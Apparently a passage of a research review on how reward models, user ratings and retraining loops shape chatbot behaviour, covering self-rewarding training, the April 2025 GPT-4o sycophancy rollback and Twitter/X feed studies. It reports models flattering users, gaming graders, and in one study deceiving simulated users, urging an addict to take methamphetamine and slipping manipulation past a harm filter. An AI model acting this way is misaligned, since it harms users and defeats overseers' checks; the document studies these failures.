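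Developers could use only the second correction, and its advantage is slight. Nearly half of its comparisons were ties, and the experiment used a single random seed.

The first result is hard to interpret because the "true quality" of each reply was scored by a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B, based on the probability it assigned to the words. The correction therefore moved the policy towards replies that the original model would have been likely to write. It may have won by keeping the policy close to its starting point, which a reset would also do. The comparisons are also between trained policies, so they cannot be used to tell whether ordinary training had made the model less truthful than it was at the start. AI models supplied both the labels and the verdicts, and no person judged any reply.

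### Updating the reward model without new labels

New comparisons can help but cost money, so two groups tried to keep the reward model up to date without buying any. Ackermann and colleagues tested their method of reweighting old comparisons on two tasks, summarising online posts and answering chatbot requests. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and judged the results. On summaries, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time after ordinary training. Updating the reward model once during training raised this to 71.4%, and updating it twice raised it to 73.6%. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, did the labelling and judging instead, the method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

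Much of this gain probably came from changing the reference policy rather than from the reweighting. Ackermann and colleagues penalise the policy for moving away from this reference, which they replace with the latest policy at each update. In a separate run that updated the reference but kept the old reward model, the win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so updating the reference accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. These figures come from one seed each, and results in the main experiment differed by two or three points between seeds.

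The weights were also much closer to equal than the theory prescribes. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns even a weight of 17,000 into about 1.01. Their experiments are good evidence for training in stages, each kept close to the one before, but they hardly test whether old judgements can be reweighted to fit a new policy.

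In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that training improves the policy. They train a policy against a reward model, pair a reply from before training with one from after it, and label the later reply as better without having a person or gold model compare the two. The reward model learns from these labels and is then used to train the policy again.

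This comes close to making the policy self-endorsing by definition. If the new policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model, the next reward model will learn from the labels that the exploit is an improvement. Shi and colleagues add several safeguards. They discard pairs in which the old reward model scores the later reply much lower, stop if the new policy wins fewer than 60% of comparisons with the old one, restart the reward model from its original version, and mix in older training data. But the first two checks depend on the old reward model's scores, so a flaw that raises those scores passes both.

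The shortcut nevertheless improved results on outside tests. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 requests with a fixed set of reference replies. All three methods start from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Who scores the replies in training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 23.1% | 34.2% | 36.4% | 37.5% |
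| A separate reward model, never retrained | 23.1% | 33.6% | 43.4% | 47.2% |
| A separate reward model, retrained as above | 23.1% | 38.4% | 54.1% | |

Part of the lead in the last row appeared before the reward model was retrained. The version with retraining was already 4.8 points ahead after round one, perhaps because Shi and colleagues chose the best of several saved versions of the policy. Retraining did raise the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences on a standard test, from 84.7% to 87.0%. All of that improvement came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while results on chat and safety barely changed or fell slightly. The assumption that later replies are better is safest where the policy was already strong, and Shi and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They also warn that the method may overoptimise if it runs for too many rounds.

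### Models that judge their own replies

In the first row of the table, the policy and the judge are the same model. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) introduced this arrangement. A model writes several replies to a request, scores them itself against written criteria, and trains on the comparison between its best and worst. A 70-billion-parameter model trained this way raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% in the first round to 20.4% in the third. Its replies also more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the rise, since judges tend to score longer replies higher.

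Shi and colleagues tested a later variant, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgements. Most of the gain came in the first round. On a second set of harder requests, the win rate rose from 20.6% to 27.7% in the first round and was 27.9% after the third. Training against a separate, fixed reward model kept producing gains over the same rounds. Shi and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, and a larger model might judge itself better. Still, a model's own verdicts can only bring out distinctions it can already draw, so such a loop will probably stop improving early.

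Language models also tend to overrate their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. The preference grew stronger when the researchers trained models to recognise their own text more reliably.

Such a bias can cause lock-in. Suppose two models write reports worth 7 and 8 points, and each adds 2 points when it scores its own work. The first scores its own report at 9 and the other at 8. The second scores its own at 10 and the other at 7. Each model scores its own report higher, so a laboratory that used its current model's scores to decide whether to switch would keep whichever model it had.

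In self-rewarding training the same bias may do less harm, because the model compares only its own replies and the 2 points cancel. They cancel completely only if every reply looks equally familiar to the model. If it overrates the replies that are more typical of its style, each round will make its writing more uniform. The bias matters more when a self-judging model has to recognise that a person, a rival or a successor has done better.

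### Simulated users and learned graders

Companies can also train on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up after a conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using other language models to simulate the users. These users wanted advice, emotional support or help with bookings, and rated the policy at the end. Over repeated rounds, the policy reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them where this raised its ratings. It told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and it encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

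Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the policy learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. An average rating, or an inspection of a few hundred conversations, could easily miss this. Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process and, in other runs, having another language model filter out harmful replies before training. Each helped in some settings, but in others the policy learned subtler manipulation that got past the filter.

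The reward models made no error in the cases where users were pleased, since users did give those ratings. A larger reward model, or one trained on more comparisons, would have predicted the ratings better and so reinforced the behavior. Pooling data and resetting the policy correct errors in estimating a standard, but they don't fix a bad standard.

Training could also affect a policy's goals. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their 2022 models could not do.

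If the grader changes, a policy that has learned to satisfy it will change its behavior to match, whereas one that has learned what users want will go on serving them. Retraining the reward model therefore improves the first policy's behavior only where the new reward model is right. The two policies behave identically as long as the grader and the users agree, so Højmark and colleagues had to create a disagreement to tell them apart. Their result concerns one training run and beliefs that the researchers had planted. It also does not show that a model will try to change its grader, as a policy that used the steering term would. But it makes a purely internal check less reassuring, since a policy that has learned to satisfy its grader will pass any test that it recognises as the grader's.

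### Raters who change

Gao and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that their gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas people's labels may not match what people want. In an early experiment with human raters, a robot hand learned to look as if it had grasped a ball, because the raters judged it from a camera image. A gold model cannot reveal this kind of error, because the experiment has no measure of what people want apart from the labels.

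In gold-model experiments, the replies change from round to round, but the gold model is fixed, so its preferences also cannot change in response to what it rates. Wolf and colleagues' reward models were therefore converging on a fixed target when they drew closer to the gold model. This is good evidence that retraining corrects estimates, but it has no bearing on lock-in through changing tastes.

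The gold score of the policy that failed to recover stayed low for two rounds, so Wolf and colleagues could see that it was stuck. If people had been rating the policy and had grown used to its replies, their ratings would have risen even though the policy had not improved, and the same run would have looked like a success. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment are more like real people, because the policy could influence them during a conversation. But the model that played them did not change during training, so no user started a conversation with tastes formed by an earlier version of the policy.

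A modified experiment could simulate such changes in raters' judgements with two copies of a gold model. Researchers would leave one copy untouched and, after each round, adjust the other to score familiar kinds of reply a little higher. Only the adjusted copy would label the next comparisons. Its scores would represent what raters report, and the frozen copy's scores would represent what the original raters would have thought. Growth in the gap between them would measure drift, and researchers could test whether pooling comparisons from all rounds slows it. Pooling probably would, because old comparisons preserve old judgements, but it would also delay the reward model in learning anything that raters had discovered since.

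The researchers would still have to choose how fast the second copy moves. In the one-number loop, that speed determined how far the raters ended up from their original ideal. The speed is a fact about people, so a simulation can't supply it.

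## Observations of deployed AI systems trained on user feedback

Observing deployed systems might show how quickly people's tastes shift toward a model's outputs. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and social media, and companies use some of their reactions to train these systems. The fullest public account of this training concerns a chatbot update that its developer withdrew within days.

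### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written principles for model behavior), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and included fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

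Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. In an invented example, a frank reply gets 8 from the primary signal and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank reply scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w, so the frank reply scores higher as long as w is below a third. Two changes that each add 0.2 to w are harmless alone, but together they raise it from 0 to 0.4, and training then favors flattery.

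OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, users seemed to like the new version. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on the same kind of rating. In the example, a switch from frankness to flattery raises users' ratings from 5 to 9, so flattery would look like an improvement in such a test.

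Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the user trial was favorable, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and planned an early-testing phase for volunteers.

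OpenAI's two accounts differ on one point. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something the company already used to teach its models. The second, published three days later, said that the update had introduced an additional signal based on them. Both can be true if the ratings had previously entered training in another way, but OpenAI did not explain the difference. It also didn't publish the weights, the results of the user trial or a training run that left out only the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

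### A biased measure or a reshaped one

User ratings could have skewed the model's training in two ways. The measure may have been biased from the start because users already rated agreeable replies too highly. Or the model may have changed the measure, if using ChatGPT led users to like such replies.

The evidence points more to bias in the feedback than to a change in users' tastes. OpenAI says that user feedback can favor agreeable replies, and people in the trial reacted well to a version that was new to them. The full release lasted about four days, which left little time for tastes to adapt, and enough users objected that OpenAI thanked them for speaking up. The episode resembles the one-number loop in which raters overvalued detail in every round, and the experiments in which a model learned to manipulate simulated users for better ratings.

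Still, some of the people who supplied the ratings had probably used earlier versions of GPT-4o for up to a year. If those versions had already changed what they liked, the accounts would not show it, because OpenAI did not compare these users with people new to the product. OpenAI did notice that users were asking for deeply personal advice far more than a year before. That changes which conversations the ratings come from. Someone describing a divorce may well reward warmth more than someone debugging a spreadsheet, so the ratings could shift even if nobody's tastes have changed.

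A longer A/B test may not show which version is better. When each group rates only the version it uses, the test compares V(new | new) with V(old | old). In a short trial, the two groups have nearly the same tastes, so the comparison is fair. A longer trial gives each group more time to adapt to its own version, so the two scores may come from different standards.

One of OpenAI's remedies was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This works well if flattery pleases people at first and irritates them later. But people who give later ratings have had longer to get used to the model. Their ratings correct the bias of first impressions, but the model has also had more time to influence the standard they judge it by. The city choosing a transport network faced the same choice between earlier and later tastes.

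### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Social media companies have trained ranking systems on users' reactions for much longer, and outsiders can study the results without the companies' help. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm, which chose tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or react in other ways.

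Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like them. Some took part more than once, giving 1,730 responses in total.

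The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much the results for the chronological feed varied between users.

| Outcome | Algorithm's feed compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side in tweets | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
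| Wish to see such tweets (all topics) | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets (politics only) | −0.18 |

Twitter found in its own experiments that its algorithm for choosing tweets made users spend more time on the platform. Yet overall they hardly preferred its choices to a plain list of recent tweets, and they liked its political choices less. Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what users said they wanted.

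The audit does not show that the algorithm changed anyone's preferences. The same people judged both feeds in the same sitting, so both sets of answers reflect the tastes they had that day. Milli and colleagues caution that the audit captured a single point in time, and that their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

They also tested a possible fix by re-ranking about twenty tweets for each person according to that person's stated preferences. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. However, the improvement came mostly from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may correct engagement's bias towards anger, but it can also reinforce their existing loyalties.

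### Switching a feed on and off

To find out whether an algorithm changes its users, researchers have to assign people to it at random and wait. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, which studied the same platform after it became X. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 users.

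People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged. Their views on policies and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, although their party loyalties did not change. They also followed more conservative accounts. If they had gone back to a chronological feed at the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never left it.

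The algorithm influences which accounts people follow, and those accounts supply the chronological feed, so the chronological feed is not a neutral baseline. Milli and colleagues had warned of this. An audit that compares the algorithmic and chronological feeds after years of use may understate the algorithm's effect, because the algorithm has shaped both.

Moving people off the algorithm had no significant effect on their attitudes or on the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in other ways, and the study did not move anyone onto the algorithm and then off it again.

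This is better evidence of a loop than the GPT-4o episode, because the algorithm changed an input to future feeds. But it does not establish that the algorithm changed users' standard for judging posts, since people may follow a new account simply because they have discovered it. To separate discovery from a change of taste, the researchers would have needed both groups to rate the same posts before and after.

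### How developers refreshed reward models

Chatbot developers first used feedback from paid raters, rather than users, to retrain models whose new replies were then rated in turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's use of iterated RLHF, with new rounds roughly once a week according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the first reward model was unreliable at comparing good replies because it had learned mainly from mediocre ones.

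Raters clearly preferred models trained this way to models trained on a fixed set of comparisons. But the raters' preferences did not match the reward model's predictions, so Anthropic needed new human judgements both for training and for measuring progress.

Meta trained its Llama 2 models in a similar way (Touvron and colleagues, 2023). At each stage, the most recent model wrote several answers to each request, and Meta trained on the answer that the reward model scored highest. Meta began with 1.5 million publicly available comparisons and kept using them throughout, much like the pooling that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment.

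Either company's raters could have grown used to the models they kept judging. Outsiders cannot check this because, as *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out, the developers did not make the data and training details fully accessible.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, reveal little about whether user ratings still enter training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training in a few general sentences that don't mention user feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions paid workers who choose between replies, but no signal from users. Both companies may still use such ratings. OpenAI was still working on sycophancy in October 2026, when PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An Era Ends", in Hungarian) reported that the company was putting more emphasis on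 getting ChatGPT to contradict users who are wrong.

OpenAI built one set of safety tests from difficult ChatGPT conversations in which its existing models had not responded ideally. It tested the factual accuracy of GPT-5.5, an earlier model, on conversations in which users had flagged errors. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that such a test should give any new model a small advantage, because it consists of the old model's failures.

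The advantage can be large. Suppose models A and B each answer a tenth of all requests badly, and their failures are unrelated.

| | Test built from A's failures | Test built from B's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 90% |
| Model B | 90% | 0% |

The two models are equally good, but a company that tested each replacement on its current model's failures would switch between them forever, like the valley's council. Testing on a random sample of requests would avoid this, because both would score 90%. OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult conversations do not represent ordinary use, but this warning does not remove the advantage a newer model has when the test is drawn from an older model's failures.

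OpenAI better handles another comparison problem, which is that its graders, policies and test questions change over time. It tells readers not to compare a new score with one from an old system card, and it publishes older models' scores alongside the new one so that all are judged by the same standard.

Both companies now look for signs that a model is trying to satisfy its grader rather than do the task. OpenAI reports when GPT-6 Astra reasons in writing about how it will be graded or monitored, and Anthropic reviewed its training data for similar reasoning. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, but the evaluator METR tested its model's ability to speed up AI research. The security company Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on resistance to malicious instructions. These outside checks would not detect a model that had changed what its users like.

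Anthropic came closer to studying users in April 2026, when its system card for Claude Mythos Preview added a largely qualitative section on their experiences. But only a limited set of partners had access to the model, and descriptions of their experiences cannot show what they would have valued if they had not used it.

The clearest disclosed example of a reshaped measure is what models say about their own circumstances. Anthropic asks its models about these when it assesses their welfare, and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave mildly positive answers. Its most frequent concern was that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Because training helped produce these answers, Anthropic cannot use them alone to judge that training, whether or not the model has any welfare.

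### Data that would show a shifted standard

Developers could test whether a chatbot changes its users' standards by randomly assigning new users to an old or a new version for six months. At the start and the end, both groups would compare the same pairs of replies, one from each version, without knowing which was which. If the groups agreed at the start but each later leaned towards the version it had used, then using it had changed their judgement.

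This would not require many people. Suppose one group chooses the new version's reply 52% of the time and the other 50%. With one comparison per person, about 10,000 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The two groups together would make up 0.004% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.

The developers would then have to determine whether users' tastes had changed or users had learned something, since users of one version might have discovered that its confident answers were often wrong. They could tell both groups about the errors in each reply and see whether the difference in preferences remained. They could also swap the versions for another six months. If preferences reversed after the swap, new information would be an unlikely explanation, as it is when tastes revert after a rule is repealed. If preferences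 persisted, either explanation would remain possible.

Researchers have run part of such a study on social media. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. Participants answered weekly surveys for two months about online dialogue, hostility between parties and their enjoyment of the platform. Asking them to rate the same set of posts each time would show whether their standards were changing too.

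To show that a closed loop exists, a developer would also have to disclose whether it trained the next version on ratings from people whose standards had moved, and whether those people then rated that version higher than the other group did.
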